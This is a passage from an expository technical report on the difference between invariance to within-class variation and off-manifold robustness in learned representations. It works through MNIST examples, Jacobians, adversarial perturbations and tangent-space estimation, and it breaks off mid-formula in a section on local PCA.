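# Invariance to within-class variation and robustness to off-manifold perturbation in learned representations

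## Two ways a representation can be insensitive

In machine learning, a representation is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input such as a photograph, a sound or a sentence. A neural network is a chain of simple calculations, called layers, whose weights are learned from examples. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the numbers at any layer form a representation of the input. Later layers, or a separate program, use the representation to name the object in a picture, find similar pictures or draw new ones. The part of the network that computes the representation is called the encoder.

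A useful representation responds to some changes in the input and not to others. A mail-sorting system should compute much the same numbers for every handwritten 7, whoever wrote it and whether or not dirt on the scanner has added specks to the image. These are two different kinds of insensitivity, though researchers often treat them as one. Handwriting varies among genuine 7s, so insensitivity to it is a case of invariance to within-class variation, where a class is the set of inputs that share a label. Specks produce an image that no writer made, so insensitivity to them is a case of robustness to off-manifold perturbation, a term based on a geometric picture of data.

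### One 7 and two changes to it

MNIST is a collection of digit images that researchers have used for decades to compare classifiers. Each image is 28 pixels wide and 28 pixels high. If each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, a scan of a 7 is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in 784-dimensional space. The distance between two images is the straight-line distance in that space, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each pixel.

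Another person's 7 might have more slant and a thicker stroke. If it differs completely from the original 7 at 60 pixels and matches it everywhere else, the distance between the two images is √60, or about 7.7. Adding grey speckle to the original, a small random shift at every pixel, gives almost the same distance when the shifts have a typical size of 0.28, because 784 × 0.28² is about 61. The two altered images are about equally far from the original in pixel terms, but a person sees the first as an ordinary 7 in different handwriting and the second as a bad photocopy of the original.

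Anyone can make the comparison between writers with real data. *Cold Case* (2019) traced the MNIST digits back to the people who wrote them, mostly US Census Bureau employees and high school students. Wagstaff (2025) reports in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* that the resulting collection, QMNIST, holds up to 29 images of the same digit by a single writer.

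Pixel distance can rank the two kinds of change in the wrong order. *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition* (Simard, Le Cun and colleagues, 1998) shows a thick, slanted 9 next to a thin, upright 9 and a thick, slanted 4. The slanted 9 is closer to the 4 in pixel distance, so a program that picks the nearest stored example misreads it as a 4. The paper describes the classical remedy as computing a representation that varies as little as possible when the pattern changes but its category does not. For written characters, such changes include position, size, slight rotation, distortion and line thickness.

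### The data manifold

Almost none of the 784-dimensional space contains digits. An image made of 784 random brightness values looks like static. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same point about pictures of faces, noting that most possible images are meaningless noise and only a small subset are valid. One can often move gradually from one valid image to another, for example by tilting the 7 a little further or thickening its stroke.

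According to the manifold hypothesis, real data lie on or near a curved surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. (A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, as the surface of the Earth does.) Simard and his co-authors construct part of such a surface by transforming an image of a digit. Rotating the image through a range of angles traces a curve in pixel space. Adding horizontal shifts, vertical shifts and changes of size extends the curve to a four-dimensional surface.

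The manifold is known exactly for some artificial data. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, use dSprites, a set of computer-drawn squares, ellipses and hearts in 64-by-64-pixel images. Each shape varies only in size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position, so its images form a four-dimensional surface in a 4,096-dimensional space. Each of the three surfaces is a class manifold, and *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines the data manifold as the union of the class manifolds.

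Nobody has a comparable list of factors for real handwriting. Koulakis and Seibold point out that with realistic data the generating process is unknown and even the number of dimensions is uncertain. Many researchers credit the manifold hypothesis with part of the success of deep learning, but Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, write that its validity "remains debated". Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, devised a statistical test that often rejects it for the vectors that language models use to encode fragments of words.

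*Representation Learning* (2012), a review by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent, gives a looser version, which requires only that genuine examples quickly become rare away from the surface, not that they lie strictly on it. The review also allows for several disconnected pieces with different numbers of dimensions, the form that *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) adopts.

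In *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues (2011) state a further, separate assumption that different classes lie along different surfaces, with regions containing few examples between them. A hastily written digit that one reader takes for a 1 and another for a 7 lies in such a region, and it is unclear which of its variations count as within-class.

### Tangent and normal directions

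Stand at one particular 7 on the data manifold and consider only very small changes. A tangent direction is a small change that stays on the manifold to first order, which means that halving the step cuts the remaining gap to the surface to about a quarter. Rotation gives an example. If s(P, α) is the image P after rotation by the angle α, then for small angles

s(P, α) ≈ P + αT,

where T, the tangent vector, is the rate at which each pixel changes as the rotation begins. To compute it approximately, rotate the image slightly, subtract the original and divide by the angle. The result is itself an array of 784 numbers, close to zero except along the edges of the stroke. In an earlier paper, Simard, Le Cun and Denker (1992), in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, used seven tangent vectors for digits: two for shifts, one each for rotation, scaling and line thickness,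 and two for distortions that shear or squeeze the character.

A normal direction is a small change at right angles to every tangent direction, and it leads off the manifold. If those seven vectors were the only tangent directions at our 7, the other 777 dimensions of the space would all be normal. Any small change splits in exactly one way into a tangent part and a normal part.

Speckle is the standard example of an off-manifold change because so little of it lies along the manifold. Random noise with no preferred direction spreads its squared length evenly over all 784 dimensions, so on average only 7/784 of that squared length, less than one percent, falls in the seven tangent directions. Real handwriting surely varies in more than seven ways, but even with 50 tangent directions the share would be about six percent. *Representation Learning* makes the general point that when data concentrate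 near a low-dimensional surface, a random corruption is typically almost orthogonal to it.

The other person's 7 is harder to place because it is far away and the manifold curves. Both 7s are genuine, but averaging them pixel by pixel gives a pale double image, so the straight line between them leaves the manifold. Simard and colleagues illustrate the curvature with an 8 that moves upward across the image. Some pixels change from white to black and back several times, which movement along a straight line cannot reproduce. A tangent direction therefore describes only how a change of handwriting begins. Measuring how a representation responds to the whole change requires comparing genuine 7s.

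### The Jacobian as a table of responses

Suppose an encoder turns the 784 pixel values into a representation of 64 numbers. Its Jacobian at an image x, written J(x), is a table with 64 rows and 784 columns. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the representation changes as one pixel gets brighter. A small change δ in the image changes the representation by approximately J(x)δ, so the table gives the response to every small change, tangent or normal. This approximation holds only near x, and a different 7 generally has a different table.

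An invented example with two pixels and one output shows what the table can reveal. The tangent direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the normal direction is (0.8, −0.6), both of length 1. Encoder A has the Jacobian (3, 4), and encoder B has the Jacobian (4, −3).

| | Response to a tangent step | Response to a normal step | Sum of squared entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A: (3, 4) | 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 | 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0 | 25 |
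| Encoder B: (4, −3) | 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0 | 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5 | 25 |

Encoder A responds to a change of handwriting but not to speckle, and encoder B does the reverse. The sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, a measure of its overall size, is the same for both, so this single figure for sensitivity can't be used to distinguish them. Determining which insensitivity an encoder has requires measuring its response to changes in specific input directions.

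### Random noise and adversarial perturbations

Speckle from a dirty scanner is random and doesn't depend on the network that will process the image. An adversarial perturbation is a change someone has chosen, usually by calculation, because it makes the network give a wrong answer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an input whose classification an attacker can switch to a class of their choice, often with a minimal change that, in images, still lets people recognise the original class.

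In a network that computes a single score from 784 inputs, the small step that changes the score most has 28 times (the square root of 784) the typical effect of a random step of the same length. A network can therefore withstand considerable random noise and still fail under a much smaller perturbation chosen to change its score.

Adversarial training is the most common countermeasure. The developer repeatedly searches for perturbations that make the current network fail, then trains the network on the altered inputs with their correct labels. NIST lists it among the most promising defences but notes that it tends to lower accuracy.

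An adversarial change can stay on the data manifold or leave it, because "adversarial" describes only how the change was chosen. If an attacker may alter any pixel, most of the available directions are normal to the manifold. An attacker who searches only among plausible ways to write a 7 for one that the network misclassifies stays on the manifold.

### Two questions to ask of an encoder

Two questions apply to any encoder: whether its representation ignores genuine variation within a class, and whether it ignores changes that move an input off the data manifold. Encoders A and B show that answering one question does not answer the other. The desired answers depend on what the representation is for.

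A mail sorter's representation should be insensitive in both ways, within limits. Simard et al. noted in 1992 that complete invariance would go too far, because a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9.

A representation used to identify writers should not be invariant to within-class variation, because the slant and stroke width that a mail sorter can discard help show who wrote a digit. *EMNIST* (2017) describes a version of the NIST character collection sorted by author, which allows writer identification but is of little use for training a digit classifier. *Multiple Instance Verification* (2024) uses QMNIST for handwriting verification, in which a system compares a query image with a set of 3 to 25 others. The people who wrote the test digits do not appear in the training data. An encoder that mapped every 7 to the same point could not distinguish one writer's 7s from another's.

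Style can even help with reading the digits. Wagstaff gives the example of a five-digit number whose last digit is a 5 but could pass for a 9. The same writer also wrote a 9 in the middle of the number, and seeing it makes a 9 in the last place less likely. A system can use this clue only if its representation still carries information about how each digit was written.

Generation is another reason to keep style, as the autoencoder shows. An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which turns the input into a representation, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the input from that representation alone. Training adjusts both networks, without labels, to make the rebuilt input as close as possible to the original. To redraw a particular 7, the decoder needs its slant and thickness. If the representation recorded only that the digit was a 7, the decoder would draw an average 7 every time.

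Invariant features discard information, and it is often hard to know beforehand which variation a task will need, especially when one representation has to serve several tasks. *Representation Learning* therefore recommends separating the factors of variation from one another and discarding as little information about the data as is practical. This advice does not extend to speckle, because random noise carries no information about which digit is on the page or who wrote it. None of the mail sorter, the handwriting examiner and the program that draws new digits needs to keep it.

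### The words "invariance" and "robustness"

Published work uses the same words for both properties. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, introduced an autoencoder trained with a penalty on the sum of squared entries in the encoder's Jacobian. They say that in their study invariance, insensitivity, robustness, flatness and contraction "all point to the same notion". Their abstract describes the learned representation as "more invariant" to most directions orthogonal to the manifold, which are the directions of speckle. Simard and his co-authors instead use "invariance" for rotation, scaling and line thickness, which are the directions of handwriting. The word "robust" does not reliably separate the two properties either, since *Representation Learning* applies it to structured variation in natural data, such as changes of lighting and shadow.

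In this report, *invariance* means that a representation is insensitive to within-class variation. *Off-manifold robustness* means that a representation, or a network's output, is insensitive to perturbations in directions normal to the data manifold. *Insensitivity* on its own covers both. In these terms, the features that the abstract of *Contractive Auto-Encoders* calls "more invariant" are off-manifold robust. A representation that stays the same when one person's 7 replaces another's is invariant, even if speckle changes it.

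## Specifying which changes should be ignored

Encoders A and B each had only one kind of insensitivity. A larger invented data set, with two classes, shows that encoders can differ in this way and still classify every genuine input correctly. Each input consists of three numbers, (a, s, n). The class, a, is −1 or +1. The style, s, varies between −1 and 1 in both classes, as slant might vary among 4s and among 9s. The third number, n, is 0 in every genuine input, like a corner pixel that stays black in every scan. The data therefore fill two parallel line segments, one for each class, 2 units apart.

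### Four encoders with perfect accuracy

The table compares four encoders for these data. It gives the distance each representation moves when the style changes by 0.5 and when noise changes n by 0.1.

| Encoder | Response to a style change of 0.5 | Response to noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0 | 0 |
| (a, s) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (a + 10n) | 0 | 1 |
| (a + 10n, s) | 0.5 | 1 |

The last encoder responds to noise in its first coordinate and to style in its second. An encoder can have either property, both, or neither. For example, (a + 10n) is perfectly invariant to style but very sensitive to noise, while (a, s) responds to style but not to noise.

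The classifier takes the sign of the first number in an input's representation. This gives the right class for every genuine input, whichever encoder is used. With the last two encoders, noise slightly larger than 0.1 can change the result. For example, an input of class +1 with n = −0.11 gives a first number of 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, so the classifier outputs −1. The first two encoders don't use n, so no value of n can change the result.

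The answer can stay correct even when the representation moves a lot. With n = −0.09, the first number of (a + 10n) falls from 1 to 0.1. The answer is still right, but this is a move of 0.9 out of the 2 units between the classes. The movement matters to someone who uses the representation to find similar inputs, but not to someone who only needs the class.

Genuine data are enough to check the style column of the table, because comparing genuine inputs with different values of s shows which encoders record style. Checking the noise column also requires inputs in which n is not 0, because (a) and (a + 10n) give identical outputs on every genuine input.

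### Why genuine data do not settle the normal directions

The same freedom exists on curved manifolds and for functions of any complexity. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. They showed that, under technical conditions, a smooth function on a surface inside a larger space can be extended to a smooth function on the whole space with any chosen rate of change in each normal direction at each point of the surface.

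The proof builds this function explicitly. Near any point of the surface, one can choose coordinates in which the first d numbers give the position along the surface and the rest are 0 on it. If f is the original function and v₁, v₂ and so on are the chosen rates, the new function near that point is

F = f(position along the surface) + v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …,

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the coordinates that vanish on the surface. There the added terms are all 0, so F equals f. A small step off the surface in the first normal direction changes F at the rate v₁. Smooth weights that add up to 1 then blend the local formulas into a single function, and because the formulas all agree on the surface, the blending does not disturb the values or rates there. The encoder (a + 10n) is the simplest case, with f = a and a chosen rate of 10. A rate of 10,000 would fit the data equally well.

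Anders and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a bank that decides on loans. Its original model gives gender, coded as +1 or −1, a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank then adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Since 0.4 × income − tax is 0 for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000, and anyone who inspects them would conclude that the model decides on financial grounds. The new model is also fragile, because an error of 0.002 in the tax figure moves the score by 2, which is more than the 1.8 difference between the scores of a man and a woman with the same income.

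They obtained the same effect in image classifiers. They trained copies of ordinary networks to give nearly the same outputs as the originals, while making the maps of the most influential pixels show the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent.

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem for functions with many outputs and extends it to the Jacobian averaged over all the data. One can add any matrix B to the normal part of that average without changing the function on the manifold, as long as B maps every direction that is tangent almost everywhere to 0. In the invented data set, s is the only such direction, so the columns of the averaged Jacobian for a and n can take any values, while the column for s is fixed. On a sphere, no direction is tangent almost everywhere, so B can be any matrix.

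These theorems concern which functions exist, but training may favour some of them over others. Mackey and colleagues stress that a network's capacity and the way it was trained both constrain its normal derivatives.

### What training does to the normal directions

In the simplest model, the score is a weighted sum, w₁a + w₂s + w₃n. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight by an amount proportional to the input it multiplies. Because n is 0 in every training example, w₃ keeps its initial value throughout training, even if that value is 10.

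Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in a small neural network. Each unit in its hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on only if it is positive. The data lie in a flat subspace of the input space, with ℓ normal dimensions out of d in total. Gradient descent changes only the components of the first-layer weights that lie along the subspace, so the normal components keep their random starting values. With k of the m hidden units active at a given input, the part of the gradient in normal directions almost certainly has a length of at least

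√(kℓ / 2md).

(The gradient is the Jacobian of an output that is a single number. It points in the direction in which that output rises fastest.)

Melamed and colleagues found that 153 dimensions hold 95 percent of the variance of MNIST images. If the images lay exactly in those dimensions, the other 631 of the 784 would be normal to the data, and with half of the hidden units active the bound would be about 0.45. The score would then change at a rate of at least 0.45 per unit of distance in a normal direction, even though nothing in the training images indicates that it should change.

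A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a small step will flip the answer, because the gradient may change along the way. A second theorem in the same paper guarantees a flip, but only when ℓ is at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). With natural logarithms and the MNIST figures, this allows at most three hidden units. The theorem is better evidence for a mechanism than for the fragility of any particular network, though the paper's experiments suggest that similar effects may occur in deeper networks.

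One remedy is to start with smaller weights, which leaves smaller weight components in the normal directions after training. Another is to penalize the squared size of the weights, which steadily shrinks the normal components because fitting the data never increases them. In the weighted sum above, this penalty would bring w₃ to 0.

Real data are rarely flat, and slight variation in n would give w₃ a weak training signal. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) studies this case using data in a thin shell, where two angles give the position on the manifold and the radius varies only a little. When the classes overlap along the manifold, so that the angles alone cannot separate them, training converges slowly in the off-manifold direction. Accuracy reached 100 percent early, but the decision boundary between the classes kept becoming more robust long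 afterwards. A developer who stops training when accuracy levels off would miss that improvement.

### A definition of relative off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give off-manifold robustness a numerical definition. Let f be one output of a model, x a point on the manifold and u a random noise vector. Project u onto the normal directions and call the result u_off. The model is ρ-off-manifold robust at x if

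E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ,

where E is the average over many draws of the noise. The ratio compares the squared response to the normal part of the noise with the squared response to all of it. If it equals 0.2, the normal part accounts for a fifth of the response to small noise and the tangent part for four fifths.

Their second definition uses no noise. On-manifold gradient alignment is the squared length of the gradient's normal part divided by the squared length of the whole gradient. A value of 0 means that the gradient lies entirely along the manifold. (Lower values mean better alignment, despite the name.)

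For very small Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the two quantities are equal. The proof takes three steps.

1. For a small step, the change in output is approximately the gradient multiplied by the step, coordinate by coordinate, and summed.
2. Squaring this sum and averaging over the noise removes the cross terms, because the coordinates of the noise are independent. What remains is σ² times the squared length of the gradient. For u_off, it is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's normal part.
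3. Dividing one by the other cancels σ² and leaves the alignment ratio.

The equality can fail for larger noise. Srinivas and colleagues point out that when the manifold is strongly curved, a long step normal to it may land on another part of the manifold, and so no longer be off-manifold.

The baseline for this ratio is a gradient in a random direction. Like speckle, it would lie almost entirely off the manifold of MNIST digits and score about 0.99. A score of 0.5 would therefore show that the gradient is much more closely aligned with the manifold than chance, even though half of the response would still come from normal directions.

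The ratio can also be low when the response to noise is large. The definition extends to a representation with several coordinates by summing the squared changes over all of them. The encoder (a + 10n, 100s) then has a ratio of about 0.01, because it responds much more to style than to noise. Noise slightly above 0.1 can still flip its answer. A requirement for off-manifold robustness should therefore limit the absolute response to noise as well as the ratio.

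The encoder (a) is the best of the four by any ordinary standard, yet its ratio is 1, the worst possible value. The data lie on two segments that run in the s direction, so s is the only tangent direction and a is a normal one. The encoder responds only to a, so the formula counts its whole response as sensitivity to off-manifold change.

### Separate and connected class manifolds

The arrangement of the classes determines whether the direction from one class to another is normal to the manifold. If each class has its own separate manifold, a small step in any tangent direction stays within the class, so a classifier can ignore all tangent directions. An input has to leave its manifold to reach another class.

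In this arrangement, no classifier can ignore normal changes of every size, because the output has to differ between a = −1 and a = +1. If it goes from −1 to +1 over that distance of 2, its slope must be at least 1 somewhere on the way. The steep part need not be near the data. For example, an output that stays flat around each segment and switches abruptly at a = 0 ignores every change shorter than 1. In general, a perfect classifier can ignore changes at every genuine input only up to half the distance between the closest inputs from different classes.

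The classes may instead share one connected manifold. Suppose someone labels the hearts in dSprites, the collection of computer-drawn shapes, as "small" or "large". As a heart grows gradually, every image along the way is genuine, but at some size the label changes. Growth is a tangent direction, but at that size it is not within-class variation. The invented data become a similar example if a takes every value from −1 to +1 and its sign determines the class. The data then fill a flat sheet, with a and s as tangent directions and n as the only normal direction. A classifier can ignore changes in n of any size, but it must respond to a, even though a is tangent.

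The evidence for common image collections favours separate manifolds. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* starts from the intuition that one can gradually turn any handwritten 2 into any other 2 without leaving the 2s, whereas the path from a 2 to an 8 passes through images that are neither. It tests this idea with image generators that are continuous functions of random noise, so the images each generator can produce form one connected set. If the real classes are disconnected, a separate generator for each class should do better than a single generator for all classes.

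On MNIST, with the same computing budget, splitting the images by class improved the image-quality score from 19.1 to 13.5, where lower is better. Splitting them at random worsened it to 23.7, so having more generators was not enough to explain the gain. But on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the random split did at least as well as the split by class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the split by class made the score much worse, and the paper suggests that each class had too few images. Schulte and Rügamer still cite the 2022 paper in 2026 as evidence that many image collections form a union of manifolds.

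### Two results about the gradient that seem to disagree

Two papers appear to reach opposite conclusions about the direction in which a classifier is most sensitive. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, argue that in a well-trained classifier the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) is orthogonal to the data manifold. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies along the manifold.

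The argument that the gradient is orthogonal to the manifold assumes that the loss is constant on the manifold near a genuine input x, because the classifier has learned to handle all such inputs about equally well. If x′ is another genuine input nearby, the loss is the same at x and x′, so by the mean value theorem the gradient at some point on the line between them has no component along x′ − x. As x′ moves closer to x, the direction of x′ − x approaches a tangent direction and the point on the line approaches x. The gradient at x is therefore orthogonal to every tangent direction, so an attacker who follows it leaves the manifold.

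The assumption can hold only approximately. Stutz and colleagues themselves found on-manifold adversarial examples, which stay on the manifold and keep their true label but are misclassified. The loss at such an input is clearly higher than at its neighbours.

The opposing result concerns a Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the true probability of each class for every input. If p(x | i) is the density of class i at x, the gradient of its log-probability for that class is

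∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j).

This is a weighted sum of the density gradients of the classes. Srinivas and colleagues take each gradient to be tangent to the data manifold by definition, since the densities define the manifold. The weighted sum is then also tangent, because a sum of tangent vectors is tangent.

Off the manifold, all the densities are 0, so the Bayes-optimal classifier is undefined. Srinivas and colleagues therefore replace the data with a slightly noisy version whose density is positive everywhere.

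In the invented data set with two separate segments and equally common classes, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a and n makes the log odds of class +1 equal to 2a/σ². The optimal classifier therefore depends only on a, and its gradient points along a. At a genuine input of class +1, the density gradient of that class is 0, and the density gradient of the other class points straight across the gap to the other segment. This direction is not tangent to either segment, but it lies in the flat sheet that contains both.

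The two results can therefore describe the same direction. The direction a is orthogonal to each class manifold, as Stutz and colleagues argue, and tangent to a connected surface that joins the classes, as the other theorem requires. "Manifold" refers to a different surface in each result.

The gradient of (a + 10n) is (1, 0, 10), which is also orthogonal to both segments, so orthogonality to the class manifolds cannot distinguish the fragile encoder from the robust one. Only the second condition does, because (1, 0, 10) points steeply out of the sheet while (1, 0, 0) stays within it.

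In practice, the estimation method may determine which surface is used. Srinivas and colleagues estimate tangent directions with an autoencoder trained on all classes together. Its decoder is a continuous function, so the surface it produces is connected even if the real classes are not. Some of the surface's tangent directions may therefore lead towards other classes.

### The data manifold and the signal manifold

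If cats and dogs are photographed in front of the same mixture of lawns, sofas and streets, the background carries no information about the label. Backgrounds still vary among real photographs, so changing the background from a lawn to a sofa keeps the image on the data manifold.

Srinivas and colleagues define a second, smaller manifold that leaves such variation out. For each image, a mask marks some pixels as signal and the rest as distractor. The distractor must have the same distribution for every class, and of the masks that meet this condition, they choose the one with the fewest signal pixels. The signal manifold is the surface formed by the signal parts alone. Changing an image's background moves it along the data manifold but off the signal manifold.

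They then prove that the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier lies on the signal manifold. If the density gradient over the distractor pixels is the same vector d for every class, the formula for the classifier's gradient at those pixels becomes d minus a weighted average of d. The weights add up to 1, so the result is 0 and the optimal classifier does not respond to the distractor pixels.

The theorem holds only if the distractor is uninformative about the label both on its own and in combination with the signal, but the definition requires only the first. Suppose an image has two pixels, each black or white with equal probability, and is labeled by whether they match. Each pixel alone is independent of the label, so a mask that keeps only one satisfies the definition, even though the optimal classifier needs both.

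In the connected version of the invented data, s is the distractor and a is the signal. The next table gives Srinivas and colleagues' ratio for the four encoders under each choice of manifold, where 0 is best.

| Encoder | Separate class manifolds (s tangent) | Connected data manifold (a and s tangent) | Signal manifold (a tangent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (a, s) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
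| (a + 10n) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| (a + 10n, s) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Each row describes a single, unchanged encoder. The encoder (a, s) has a perfect score when the reference is the connected data manifold but not when it is the signal manifold, because its response to style then counts as a response to off-manifold change. Insensitivity to s is called invariance relative to the data manifold and off-manifold robustness relative to the signal manifold, so two researchers could measure the same response in the same network and report it under different names.

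The signal manifold is less useful for handwriting. Srinivas and colleagues say that ordinary MNIST has no distractor, because the whole digit helps to predict the label and the background is empty. Like the lawn behind a dog, slant and stroke width are irrelevant to the label, but they affect the same pixels that show which digit it is, so no mask can isolate them. A definition based on directions instead of pixels could, but Srinivas and colleagues leave that to future work. For digits, one therefore has to name the irrelevant variation explicitly.

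### Writing the specification

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) treats the manifold as one of four choices required to assess robustness. The manifold may contain the inputs of one class, all inputs that share a meaning, or a set of points in a model's internal space. The other choices are the property that must survive, the measure of a change's size, and the kinds of change allowed. Together, the four choices determine the size of the smallest allowed change to each input that destroys the property.

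For the encoder (a + 10n), with the correct class as the property and straight-line distance as the measure, that number is 0.1 if only n may change. If a, s and n may all change, it is 1/√101, or about 0.0995. For the encoder (a), it is 1. A claim such as "robust to 0.1" is therefore incomplete without a list of allowed changes.

The size of a change also matters when deciding whether to ignore it. The same kind of change can be listed under both "ignore" and "keep", with a different size for each. For example, a mail sorter should ignore a slight rotation but not a half turn. Slant and stroke width, which a mail sorter should ignore, would be listed under "keep" for a handwriting examiner.

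The form below has a mail sorter as its example, with invented sizes.

| Entry | What to write | Example: mail sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the representation is for | Naming the digit |
| Manifold | Which inputs count as genuine, and whether the classes are separate or connected | Scanned digits, with a separate manifold for each digit |
| Keep | Changes that must alter the representation, with the smallest size that matters | Any change of digit, including a half turn of a 6 |
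| Ignore | Genuine variation that must not matter, with its largest size | Rotation up to 15 degrees; stroke width from half to double |
| Resist | Changes that no genuine input shows, with their largest size and whether chance or an attacker chooses them | Random speckle with a typical size of 0.28 per pixel |
| Stable quantity | Whether the representation or only the final answer must hold still, and how much movement is acceptable | The final answer, for 99 percent of images |

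## Estimating the data manifold and its tangent directions

Testing an encoder against such a specification requires the tangent directions at each input, and for real data these have to be estimated. Of the five main methods, the first uses a person's knowledge of the data, the second uses nearby examples, and the other three use a trained network.

### Known transformations

For known harmless changes, such as shifts and rotations, the small-difference calculation described earlier gives the tangent vectors. Transforming the image by the same small amount forwards and backwards, then dividing the difference between the two results by twice that amount, gives a more accurate estimate. Halving the amount then cuts the error to about a quarter.

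Simard and colleagues avoid choosing a step size by blurring the image with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) filter, which makes brightness a smooth function of position. If f_x and f_y are the horizontal and vertical rates of change of brightness, and x and y are measured from the centre, the tangent vector is y·f_x − x·f_y for rotation, x·f_x + y·f_y for scaling and √(f_x² + f_y²) for line thickness. Computing these takes a few operations per pixel. A few tangent vectors can cover many transformations, because the vectors for two shifts and one rotation combine to give a rotation about any point.

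For digits of 16 by 16 pixels, a blurring filter with a standard deviation of one pixel worked best. More blur closed the lower loop of some 5s, so the program misclassified them as 6s. Less blur shortens the distance over which the straight-line approximation holds. Simard and colleagues also shifted a 3 sideways and compared it with ten stored digits. Matching by ordinary pixel distance gave the wrong digit once the shift exceeded 2 pixels, while a distance that ignored movement along the tangent vectors gave the right one for shifts of up to 5 pixels.

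The method misses any variation not on its list, such as a crossbar through a 7. It can also fail when two transformations act together. Software often shifts and rotates images by bilinear resampling, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the nearest old ones, so the rate of change differs on the two sides of a pixel. Bounja and Sakat (2026) show in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* that this can be a problem for combined transformations. Simard and colleagues had written in 1998 that it was no problem in practice and that either of the two rates could be used.

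Suppose a white pixel, with brightness 1, lies between two black ones. Shifting the image 0.3 pixels in either direction lowers the pixel's brightness to 0.7. If a rotation moves this part of the image 0.3 pixels to the right and a shift moves it 0.3 pixels to the left, the movements cancel and the pixel stays at 1, but adding the two separate changes predicts 0.4. Smaller steps don't reduce the relative error, because the error shrinks only in proportion to the step.

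Bounja and Sakat derived a correction that treats the transformations jointly. They tested how well it predicts the margin, the gap between a classifier's scores for its chosen class and a competing one. Compared with adding up separately corrected responses, it cut the typical error by 40 percent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and by 43 percent on the larger photographs of ImageNetV2. In a further test with 16,384 transformed images, the correction reduced wrong predictions of whether the classifier's answer would change only from 11.97 to 10.23 percent. Taking differences directly along each combined direction gave 10.00 percent but required more computation. Someone who needs only a few combined directions can therefore apply the transformations together and take the differences directly.

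### Local principal component analysis

Nearby examples can reveal directions that nobody thought to list. The standard method, local principal component analysis (local PCA), has three steps.

1. Find the k examples x₁, …, x_k closest to the input x.
2. Compute their mean m and their covariance matrix C = (1/k) Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C and keep the d with the largest eigenvalues.

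The eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the neighbours along its eigenvector. The neighbours spread widely along the manifold and hardly at all across it.

For example, suppose genuine inputs have two pixels and lie on the curve y = x²/2. At the point (0, 0) the true tangent is horizontal. The four nearest examples have x-values of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and scanner noise has moved their y-values by −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. The examples are then (−1, 0.4), (−0.5, 0.225), (0.5, 0.025) and (1, 0.6), with mean (0, 0.3125). The variance is 0.625 in x and 0.045 in y, and the covariance is 0.025. The eigenvalues are 0.626 and 0.044, and the leading eigenvector is (0.999, 0.043), which is 2.5 degrees from the true tangent.

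The next table repeats the calculation with the same noise but with the neighbours closer together or further apart.

| x-values of the neighbours | Error of the estimated tangent | Share of variance along it |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.05, ±0.1 | 63 degrees | 69 percent |
| ±0.5, ±1 | 2.5 degrees | 93 percent |
| ±3, ±6 | 90 degrees | 67 percent |

In the smallest neighbourhood, the noise is as large as the spread along the curve, while in the largest, the curve rises so steeply that most of the variance is vertical.

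Kaslovsky and Meyer (2011), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation*, worked out which sizes can succeed. For a neighbourhood of radius r on a d-dimensional manifold in D dimensions, with noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and leaving out constants that depend on the required confidence, the quantity

r²/(d + 2) − Kr⁴ / (2(d + 2)²(d + 4)) − σ²(√d + √(D − d))

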